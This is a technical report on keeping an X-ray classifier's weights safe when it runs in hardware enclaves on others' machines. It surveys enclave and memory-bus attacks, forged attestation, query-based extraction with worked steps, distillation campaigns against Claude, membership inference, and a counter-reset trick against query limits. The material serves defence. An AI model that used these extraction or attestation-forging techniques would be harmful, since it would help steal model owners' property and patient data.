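These overheads could be higher on current hardware. The test used two machines, each with a Tesla P40, an old graphics processor, and the inference test ran without the cache that normally speeds up text generation. Both choices lengthen the calculation, which reduces the network's share of the total time.

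IOValve needs whole machines because its protection depends on keeping the operator's software off the processor that runs the model. In a rented virtual machine, the hypervisor would run on that processor and share its caches and other parts with the model. A company that fine-tunes a large language model already rents complete servers, but a hospital with a small classifier would pay for capacity it doesn't use.

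The design also depends on the operator's physical security. A technician could bypass the control program by plugging in a second network card. Lee and colleagues count this as a physical attack and exclude it.

IOValve suits chatbots poorly because prompts and answers vary unpredictably in length, so the packets must be large enough for long ones and are mostly empty for the rest. It suits X-ray scoring much better because an uncompressed 224 × 224 image takes up 49 kibibytes and fits in a 64-kibibyte packet. Sending one such packet a second comes to 5.7 gigabytes a day in each direction, which an ordinary office connection can carry. If the hospital has no card of its own, IOValve can store all the images on the cloud's card before scoring begins and hold back the results until later.

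This arrangement would protect the company much less, because IOValve protects only the data owner's secrets and does not put the model in an enclave on the main machine. A technician who could read that machine's memory could copy the model.

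## Taking the model from the host machine

To score an X-ray, the enclave has to hold the company's decrypted weights in a third party's memory chips. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs, while each image is there for only seconds. If someone copies the weights even once, the company can't undo the theft.

### What a model owner needs

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic requires that only the inference service, not the host's operating system, can read the weights and architecture. The model owner must be able to confirm which software receives the weights and trace what that software does with them, to make sure it doesn't log or copy them.

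For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper refers to a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which defines five levels of protection for weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, aim to stop state-backed thieves. At these levels the enclave must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created and kept inside an enclave, and experts must audit and sign the code in advance. An X-ray classifier does not need this much protection, but current hardware falls short of these requirements because Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks.

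An attacker may be able to steal the model without attacking the enclave. In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples, the attacker takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, edits the key vault's policy and decrypts the weights directly. Running the vault on the owner's own machine avoids this, but the owner must then secure the vault and check attestation reports correctly. RAND's top security levels effectively require the vault to run inside the enclave, which is difficult if the enclave has nowhere safe to keep a key during a restart.

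### How memory encryption works

The X-ray reconstructions in *CIPHERSTEAL* were possible because the encryption repeats itself. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, a 2024 paper on stealing models from enclaves, give the calculation for each 16-byte block as

m = T(a)

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here v is the block's contents, a is its address, T turns the address into a mask m, P is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. At a given address, only v can change over time, so a repeated ciphertext c means a repeated value.

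The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor cannot check whether a block is the latest version. Suppose the billing count in memory has risen from 200 to 5,000. Someone who can write to the memory chips could put the old ciphertext back, and the processor would decrypt it and accept 200 as the count.

Comparing ciphertexts reveals little about the weights, because they do not change after loading and each block holds four 32-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. Comparisons reveal more about results that the program keeps writing to the same address. They also reveal more about data with few possible values, because an observer can learn which ciphertext belongs to each value.

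Intel's older SGX for desktop processors avoided both problems by varying the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) says Intel dropped this on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on access control to prevent replays. A table records who owns each page of memory, and the processor checks it before allowing access. This stops the host's software from overwriting the enclave's pages, but it doesn't stop a device wired to the memory chips.

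### Copying what the model does

Yuan and colleagues showed that an operator could use repeated ciphertexts to build a working substitute for a secret model. They trained a neural network to produce the substitute's weights from a record of which memory writes left the ciphertext unchanged while the secret model ran.

The attacker needs to know the model's input type, such as chest X-rays, and whether the model sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. The attacker does not need the architecture or suitable test images, and does not query the model. One run is enough for a yes-or-no classifier. For a model that chooses among k classes, the method builds k yes-or-no models from at least k runs, so choosing among fourteen diseases would take at least fourteen runs.

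The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which were 77% to 97% accurate on test data. Their tests included chest X-rays. These substitutes do a similar job to the original model but have different weights. A diagnostic model with 77% accuracy would be hard to sell, though a thief could train it further. The substitutes also made it easier to infer whether a particular record was in the original's training data, which matters to any hospital that supplied the company with training images.

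In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) went further on AMD by choosing values for the processor to encrypt and comparing the resulting ciphertexts. They recovered parts of the guest kernel's memory, encryption keys and passwords. AMD's newer processors can hide ciphertexts from the host, which blocks both attacks unless the attacker taps the memory hardware.

### Software that defeats the processor's checks

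Other attacks on AMD target the security processor, a small separate processor on the chip that sets up the ownership table and signs attestation reports. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, exploits how the chip's components exchange data. The motherboard's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted, configures some of the routes between these components. The researchers changed these routes to divert the security processor's writes while it was setting up the table, so the table failed to stop the host from reading and changing an enclave's memory.

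They could also forge attestation reports and switch on debug mode without detection. In debug mode, the host can use the security processor to decrypt an enclave's memory, and so could copy the company's weights page by page.

In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde tricked the security processor into changing settings that the hypervisor could not change itself. This switched off the check that stops other devices from reading an enclave's memory. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and worked every time. The paper treats the two attacks as examples of a wider weakness in AMD's design, so patching each one may not be enough.

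A third attack, BadFuse, takes the secret from which AMD's attestation keys come. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret s₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version n receives only sₙ. It can calculate the secrets of older versions but not newer ones, because the hash can't be reversed. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to impersonate new firmware. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to recover the root secret on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which let them sign reports for any firmware version.

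AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because an attacker using BadFuse must first exploit an earlier flaw that AMD had already disclosed. But AMD cannot change the code containing that flaw after manufacture, and an operator can reinstall old firmware. The company that owns the model should therefore refuse to release it to any Milan processor.

The table lists the main 2025 and 2026 software attacks on SEV-SNP. The RMPocalypse entry draws on Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*.

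| Attack | Processors | Access needed | What the attacker gains | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles (2025) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Kernel memory, keys and passwords | Option to hide ciphertexts on newer chips |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Administrator rights during set-up | Ability to corrupt an enclave's memory | Firmware updates |
| FABRICKED (2026) | Zen 5, with a Zen 4 update | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Memory access, forged reports and debug mode | Firmware updates |
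| BREAKFAST (2026) | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Memory access, forged reports and debug mode | Acknowledged, with two entries in the public flaw catalogue |
| BadFuse (2026) | Zen 3 (Milan) | Host administrator rights and control of firmware | Root secret and forged reports | No action planned |

AMD's rating for the FABRICKED flaw could mislead a model owner. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives it a medium score of 5.9 and lists no loss of confidentiality, even though the researchers could use it to read an enclave's memory. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the lowest firmware security versions that the model owner's release policy should accept, 0x1C for AMD's Genoa processors and 0x5 for Turin.

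On Intel TDX, the attacks described earlier can reveal a model's structure. A convolution and a pooling layer execute different instructions, so an operator who steps through the program one instruction at a time can work out the order and rough size of the layers. This leakage matters little if the company uses a published design such as DenseNet121. Li and colleagues point out that attestation identifies the software but does not limit this leakage.

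The weights are harder to get. Rauscher and colleagues read TDX memory at 52.6 bits a second, and at that rate a 31.2-megabyte model would take about 55 days to copy. The model's key is short enough to copy in seconds, so the public code should erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the model.

### Devices on the memory bus

Someone who can open the server can tap the connection between the processor and its memory. The attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

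The Battering RAM attack uses a device that behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory, then redirects some memory accesses to addresses the attacker controls. It can also replay old memory contents. The device costs less than €50 and needs only limited access to the motherboard, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. The team's earlier attack, BadRAM, made a memory module report twice its true size. Battering RAM bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD released for BadRAM.

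WireTap is a passive attack that records ciphertexts and uses their repetitions to work out secrets. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used it to extract an SGX attestation key in 45 minutes. According to SecurityWeek, the machine had Intel's fully trusted status at the time.

TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extends WireTap to newer DDR5 memory. They extracted an Intel key that certifies a machine's other attestation keys, which let them sign reports for any SGX or TDX enclave. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though those processors hide ciphertexts from the host. Earlier research estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000. The attack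 takes about three minutes and also requires control of the host's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A malicious operator already has that control.

| Attack | How it works | Equipment cost | Affected processors | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
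| WireTap | Records ciphertexts | Up to $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Records ciphertexts | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | Intel certification key, and a program's signing key on AMD |

The cost range for the two DDR4 attacks comes from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affects every DDR4 system that runs these protections.

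BadFuse (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that an attacker can steal a kind of AMD secret with software alone, without physical access to the machine. Researchers had previously taken the same kind of secret by disturbing the chip's power supply, which usually means opening the case. Shen and Qin's attack worked only on the older Milan generation.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory sees its contents, and one who has an attestation key can pretend to run an enclave that doesn't exist.

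A thief who takes a key from a server unrelated to the hospital can use an ordinary program to sign a report containing the approved values and the thief's own public key. The company's vault then encrypts the model's key for the thief. The hospital's real enclave is untouched and keeps running normally.

The thief still needs the encrypted model file and any other credentials the vault requires, such as Azure's identity token. An insider at the operator could get both more easily than an outsider. The thief could also use the same forged report to persuade the hospital to send them its X-rays.

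If the company's policy accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, its model is only as safe as the most poorly guarded such processor in the world. The chip's design also matters. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can expose it. AMD's security processor handles its attestation keys, and the TEE.fail attack on AMD did not extract an attestation key.

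Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a graphics processor in another computer. They then ran programs with no protection while appearing to use a confidential graphics processor. The company therefore needs proof that the CPU and the graphics processor are in the same machine, in addition to checking each one separately.

### Physical attacks and the three placements

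Intel and AMD do not treat these physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) said that its server memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection" and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

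AMD made an exception in December 2025, though, when it released updates against another attack that required physical access and could run an attacker's code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an additional layer of defence. Under its rule, AMD can still release firmware fixes where they are possible, but changing the memory encryption requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to the processor's internal code could not change the encryption.

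The vendors' position is reasonable only where somebody else guards the machine.

On the hospital's premises, the exclusion leaves out the company's main adversary. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote it, wants enclaves to keep theft by a machine's owner from being "economically or logically viable". An enclave that can be defeated with a device costing less than €50 falls well short of that goal if the model's licence costs thousands.

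In the hospital's cloud account, the cloud provider's physical security replaces the protection that the chip lacks. The company still needs to know that it is sending its key to a machine in that data centre, because a thief with a stolen Intel key could imitate such a machine from anywhere.

If a neutral operator hosts the machine, the risk of someone taking the model depends on the site's physical security. A small research institute may let its technicians work alone and unobserved, so the company should inspect the site before trusting it. The company should also ask whether the hospital could persuade or pay a technician there to help take the model.

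### Adding a graphics processor

A larger model would need a graphics processor, which gives the weights another place to leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to include one:

- **One enclave, on the graphics processor.** The weights and images arrive encrypted, and only the graphics processor can decrypt them. The main processor passes on data it cannot read.
- **Two connected enclaves.** An enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, then encrypts them again for the graphics processor. Both enclaves must be secure.
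- **An extension of the main enclave.** The system attaches a graphics processor without its own enclave features and blocks other software from using it. Data travel to it unencrypted, and the paper warns that this design is not airtight.

A single enclave on the graphics processor exposes the least, because the weights never appear unencrypted on the main processor. But the public code that checks images and scores would also have to run in that enclave, or the images would need a second one.

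To save money, some designs keep a small part of the model in an enclave and send the rest, disguised, to an ordinary graphics processor. *Game of Arrows* (2025) found that the light disguises it examined share a weakness because they leave similarities in the direction of the weights. Attacks that compare disguised weights with a public model work best when the secret model started as a copy of that public model.

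*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack without that limitation. To save time, some systems build their disguises from a fixed set of secret vectors prepared in advance. Each query gives the attacker more linear equations involving those vectors, and after enough queries the attacker can solve for them exactly. Even perfect enclave hardware would not prevent the attack. A company with a small classifier can avoid the problem by running the whole model on the main processor.

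### Checking which machine gets the key

A location check extends ordinary attestation by testing whether a particular chip belongs to an organisation that guards its machines. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation reads each chip's unique identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then issues a certificate for that identifier. Before releasing the model's key, the company's vault compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the verified attestation evidence.

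The check works even against a stolen key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. A thief who took a key from a second-hand server could forge a report, but the report would identify that server. Checking the certificate added about 5 milliseconds, or 36% of the normal verification time for TDX.

Several other schemes do the same job. The assessments in this table come from *TEE Anchor*, which presents itself as the better alternative.

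| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Covers only AMD and is intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a security module called a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
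| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations | Requires costly inspections and a majority vote |

None of these schemes can detect a dishonest technician inside the approved building. If the machine is in the hospital, a location check would confirm that the model is going to a machine the hospital can open. The check would still stop thieves elsewhere from using keys stolen from other chips, so the company should approve only that one chip.

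### Hardware that resists tampering

Intel's newer processors offer a memory mode that detects altered data. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It does not stop a device that only reads memory traffic, because repeated ciphertexts remain visible. WireTap proposes varying the encryption with each write, putting more unpredictable data in each block, and encrypting the signature in attestation reports. Varying the encryption would address the cause but requires new processors.

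Until then, the company could supply a server in a sealed case that erases the memory and shuts down when someone opens it. The company's staff would have to do all repairs. The case makes tampering slower and riskier, but a patient attacker might still find a way past its sensors. The hospital's technicians also couldn't inspect the machine, so the hospital should keep it behind its own firewall.

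### Revoking keys

If the company suspects that someone has compromised a chip, it can remove that chip from its release policy immediately. *TEE Anchor* points out that the processor's manufacturer may take longer to revoke a key. *SGX.fail* describes how Intel can also restore trust in SGX after some attacks by updating the processors and issuing new attestation keys. That does not help against a physical attack that still works after the update.

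Revocation only prevents future releases. A thief who already has the weights can keep using them, and changing the key that wraps the model's data key does not help if the thief has the data key itself. The company should encrypt each hospital's copy, and each new version, with a separate key so that one stolen key opens only one copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every use of the vault and, for high-risk models, connecting it only when the enclave needs a key. Both measures suit a service that loads its model once each morning. If the vault releases a key at 7 a.m. and again at 3 a.m., the company can ask the hospital whether the server restarted. If it did not, someone may have used a forged report to get the key.

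### Watermarks and contracts

A watermark can help the company trace a stolen copy. Before sending each hospital its copy of the model, the company could train that copy to give its own unusual sequence of high and low scores on forty secret test images. If an unrelated model's answers were like coin tosses, it would match all forty with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

Watermarking works only if the company finds the stolen model and can test it. Further training might weaken the watermark, and a thief with copies from two hospitals could compare them to find the differences. A substitute model built from ciphertexts, as in *HyperTheft*, might not contain the watermark.

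A watermark also creates a problem for the hospital, because a model that gives special answers to secret images contains a backdoor. The hospital cannot easily tell a harmless watermark from one that leaks patient data. The company should disclose that the watermark exists and let an independent examiner test it. Since each hospital's copy is different, the examiner would have to approve each one.

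Where the hardware does not protect the model, a contract could require the hospital to record every time someone opens the server, have two people present for repairs, allow inspections and pay damages if its watermarked copy appears elsewhere. These terms may deter a hospital that wants to protect its reputation and budget, but they have less effect on a technician who plans to sell the model and disappear. The company could limit its loss by offering an older model on hospital premises and running its newest one only in a guarded data centre.

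## Copying the model by querying it

A hospital can learn about the model without opening the server, from the scores the enclave returns for each image. None of the protections described so far prevents this, because the service is meant to take an image and return fourteen scores. The hospital also chooses the images, so it can submit ones designed to reveal how the model works instead of real patients' X-rays.

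### Solving for the weights

The simplest case is logistic regression. This model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and an attacker knows the form of the model but not the numbers 2, −1 and 0.5. The attacker can recover z from any score, because z = ln(score / (1 − score)), and so needs only three queries to find the three numbers.

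| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | z | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | The bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | The first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | The second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The calculation gives the exact bias and weights if the service returns unrounded scores. If the service rounds them to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the same calculation gives a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98, which is still a fairly close copy of the model.

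More queries remove the remaining error. The attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and searches for the value of x₁ at which the answer changes from 0.62 to 0.63. This happens at x₁ = 0.0054, where the true score must be 0.625. The answer changes from 0.92 to 0.93 at x₁ = 1.0062, where the true score is 0.925. Between these points, z rises by 2.0015 while x₁ rises by 1.0007, so the weight is 2.00. A binary search can find each point to within a millionth in about 20 queries.

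Even yes-or-no answers reveal most of the model. If "yes" means a score above 0.5, the answer flips at x₁ = −0.25 when x₂ is 0, and at x₂ = 0.5 when x₁ is 0. The first weight must be 4 times the bias and the second −2 times the bias. That is enough to reproduce every yes-or-no answer, but not the scores.

Copying a logistic regression with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Copying one that scored 224 × 224 X-rays directly from their pixels would take 50,177, and the same queries would recover the parameters for all fourteen findings.

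In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's online services. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, and would have cost between $0.40 and $20 at BigML's prices at the time. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. When a service returned only labels, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

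These attacks aim for an exact copy, one that gives the same answer as the original for every possible input. An attacker who only wants a useful model can instead make an imitation, which has different weights but does the same job about as well.

### Recovering a neural network exactly

Neural networks are harder to solve, but many have a structure that helps the attacker. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, makes the output change at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off. An attacker can use these switching points to recover the network one layer at a time:

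1. Move along a straight line through the possible inputs until the output's slope suddenly changes. One neuron has just switched.
2. Measure the slope on both sides of that point, in every input direction. The differences are proportional to the neuron's weights.
3. Work out on which side the neuron is active.
4. Repeat this for the other neurons in the layer, then use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one.

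If a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, the output's slopes in x₁ and x₂ change by 6 and −3 when the neuron switches on. From these changes the attacker can work out the ratio of the weights, 2 to −1, but not the original weights. The attacker doesn't need them, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

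Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) and used it to recover a network of 100,000 parameters with about 3 million queries in under an hour. They argued that it would be very surprising if neural networks resisted the approach, because cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs, and nobody designs neural networks to do so.

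Later attempts rarely got past the third layer. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), this was because the equations for deeper layers often contained too little information, and because the attack treated neurons in later layers as part of the layer it was solving. After correcting both faults, Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. The error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

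These attacks required the attacker to know the network's architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for convolutional networks, which include most X-ray classifiers. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so all its weights outside that patch are zero. If the recovered weights fill a 5 × 5 square, the filter is 5 × 5. The smallest distance between two such squares is the distance the filter moves at each step. The researchers identified the architecture of every network they tested. For one with two convolutional layers, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes of computation.

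Labels alone are now enough to copy small networks too. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals at least 98% of the time when tested on random noise, rather than on the kinds of picture the networks had learned to classify.

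The table shows how long each attack would take at 1,800 images an hour, the most that one X-ray process can score with a two-second deadline.

| Target | Answers the attacker sees | Queries | Time at 1,800 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 224 × 224 pixels | Unrounded scores | 50,177 | 28 hours |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Raw outputs | 1.5 million | 34 days |
| Network with 100,000 parameters | Raw outputs | 3 million | 69 days |
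| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels | 5.3 billion | 338 years |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels | 106 billion | 6,700 years |

The company's model is much larger than any of these targets. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the attacks depend on high-precision arithmetic, usually 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks. The paper concludes that they do not apply to its own larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit numbers. DenseNet121 has about eight million weights and normally runs in 32-bit arithmetic. The attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any input and adjust it by tiny amounts, but an ordinary greyscale image allows only 256 levels for each pixel. For now, exact recovery is therefore a much greater threat to a small model than to this one.

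Physical access to the chip could let an attacker target more kinds of network. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Coqueret and colleagues combined queries with measurements of a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The emissions showed which neurons were active, which let them extend the attack to networks that were not fully connected. A hospital that runs its own server could take such measurements while submitting images of its choice.

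Researchers have also copied parts of large commercial models by querying them. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20. In such a model, this layer turns one or two thousand internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible words. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers. With enough answers, an attacker can work out how many internal numbers there are and recover the layer, up to a change of coordinates. The X-ray model is safe from this method because it reduces 1,024 internal numbers to only fourteen scores.

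### A defence that did not last

A company could also try to train its model to resist these attacks. TraintoDefend, a method from 2025, pushes neurons toward similar weights during training so that they switch on and off together, which should prevent an attacker from measuring them separately. In the reported tests, existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that neurons with similar weights don't necessarily switch together. The older attack could still measure these neurons, but it confused them with one another because it compared only some of their weights. A rule that compared all the available weights and the bias raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% in six small networks, so the older attack had failed because of a weakness in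 its program rather than the strength of the defence.

Wu and colleagues tested only the protected first layer. Their attacker faced no query limits or input checks, so their result does not show how well those defences work.

### Training an imitation

The hospital can also imitate the model without this mathematics. It saves each X-ray with its fourteen scores and trains its own network to give the same scores. At 500 X-rays a day, its ordinary work produces 182,500 examples a year, which it has already paid for. A score is also more useful for training than a label, because it distinguishes a nearly certain prediction from a borderline one.

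The number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic hardly affect this kind of copying. The queries do not look suspicious, because every image is a real patient's X-ray. The copy may be poor at rare findings, because the hospital has few examples of them, but it could still be good enough for the hospital to cancel its contract.

AI companies have reported large-scale copying of language models through queries. They call it distillation, which is a common and legitimate technique when a company uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to copy abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account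 limit would have had to be very low to make a difference.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The US agencies say the firms spread their requests across many providers and intermediaries, switched routes when one was blocked, and checked the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. They also say the firms developed their models faster and more cheaply as a result. These are accusations by an affected company and its government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI development relies on the practice.

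The X-ray company has an advantage over a public chatbot service because it knows its customers and signs a contract with each of them. It can forbid imitating the model in the contract and limit each hospital's queries. But hospitals in the same group could pool their scores, so the company should consider their combined number of queries.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Queries can also reveal information about the patients whose X-rays the company used to train the model. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a patient's record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Models tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they were trained on. If all the training images came from a tuberculosis clinic, learning that a patient's X-ray was among them would suggest that the patient had been treated there.

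The attacker typically gathers similar data, trains a substitute model on part of it, and compares the substitute's responses to images it was trained on with its responses to other images. The attacker then trains a second model to recognise the difference and applies it to the real model's answers.

*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Arm's design for enclaves on phones and similar devices helps. An attacker outside the enclave could see only the model's labels, while an attacker who had an unprotected model could also use its weights. The table shows how often each attacker was right when it had a dataset similar to the model's training set and just as large.

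| Model and pictures | Attacker with the weights | Attacker with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 100 kinds of object | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| AlexNet, faces | 84.9% | 69.0% |
| ResNet18, 100 kinds of object | 91.9% | 85.8% |
| ResNet18, faces | 84.1% | 81.4% |

The researchers report that, across all their tests, the enclave reduced the attacker's success by an average of 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18, or 8.3 overall. The nine differences they list for ResNet18 average 4.8, which would make the overall figure 8.6. The protection is modest by either figure, and an attacker who saw only labels was still right about 77% of the time on average for ResNet18.

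In three of the eighteen tests, the attacker did better with labels than with the weights, by as much as 10.6 points. All three used the dataset with ten kinds of object, and in each the attacker had similar data, but less of it than the model's training set contained. A capable attacker with the weights could ignore them and use the labels, so these cases probably reflect a poorly trained attack rather than a danger created by the enclave.

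The researchers ran Arm's enclave on a simulator because no suitable processor existed yet. Their speed measurements are therefore approximate, but the simulator matters little for these attacks, which depend only on what the attacker can see. The percentages may not apply to chest X-rays. The X-ray service also returns scores, which reveal more than labels do. If the company has promised confidentiality to the patients in its training set, it should test the model for this weakness before sending it to any hospital. It could also train with differential privacy, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

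### What the public code can limit

The public code sits between the hospital and the model, so it can enforce rules that the hospital cannot switch off.

| Rule | Effect on exact recovery | Effect on imitation | Cost to an honest hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of images | Can make it take years | Small if the limit allows normal use | None in normal use, but the hospital cannot rescore its archive |
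| Return whole percentages | Requires more queries | Very small | Almost none |
| Return yes-or-no answers | Requires far more queries | Makes each example less useful | The hospital cannot sort patients by urgency or choose its own threshold |
| Refuse images that do not look like X-rays | Blocks many artificial inputs | None | The service may refuse unusual but genuine X-rays |

All four rules only slow copying down, including rounding, which also narrows the channel for leaking patient data. Wu and colleagues describe work by Noman and colleagues in which rounding defeated the original attack on neural networks by hiding the tiny output differences it measured. An improved attack took larger steps between queries and still recovered the models.

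The query limit is the most useful rule for the company. If the hospital scores about 15,000 X-rays a month, a limit of 20,000 leaves room for busy periods. At that limit, the attack that used 1.5 million queries would take about six years. An attacker could still copy a logistic regression in under three months, so a company with a very simple model cannot rely on this limit.

The company can also express the limit in bits. Fourteen whole percentages carry at most 93 bits, so 20,000 answers carry at most 1.86 million bits, or 233 kilobytes. The model's eight million weights take up 256 million bits. If the weights were random numbers, copying them all would take at least about 11 years at that rate, or 76 years with yes-or-no answers. Real weights are not random and their last digits hardly matter, so a good approximation of them needs fewer bits, and an imitation of the model can need far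 fewer still.

Input checks work best against the artificial images that exact recovery requires. The public code can require whole-number pixel values and reject long series of nearly identical images. It could also require a digital signature from an approved scanner, which would make artificial images much harder to submit. But scanners that sign their images may be rare, and a hospital would have to replace or update any that don't.

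### Keeping the count after a restart

A query limit depends on a counter, and the hospital may control the disk that stores it. Suppose the public code saves the count in an encrypted file. The hospital could reset it as follows:

1. At the start of the month, when the count is 0, it copies the encrypted file without needing to read it.
2. It submits 20,000 images, and the service refuses the next one.
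3. It shuts down the virtual machine, puts the old file back and restarts.
4. The enclave obtains its keys as usual, decrypts a genuine file and finds a count of 0.

The same trick works against a billing count kept on disk, and encrypting the file doesn't prevent it. The hospital could also start two copies of the enclave from the same file and use the full limit on each, and both copies would pass attestation.

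*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for small devices such as sensors with a built-in camera. The device keeps its count in storage that only the protected part of its processor can reach. The model's supplier signs an authorisation that names a user and sets the total number of inferences allowed. Each of the user's requests must carry a signature and a number higher than the current count, and the device refuses further requests once the user reaches the limit.

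The device saves the new count after the model runs but before it returns the result, so a user who cuts the power early to avoid using up a query also loses the answer. In the researchers' tests, the device rejected a repeated request, a request over the limit and one with a forged model identity. The whole system added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference that took 1.16 seconds.

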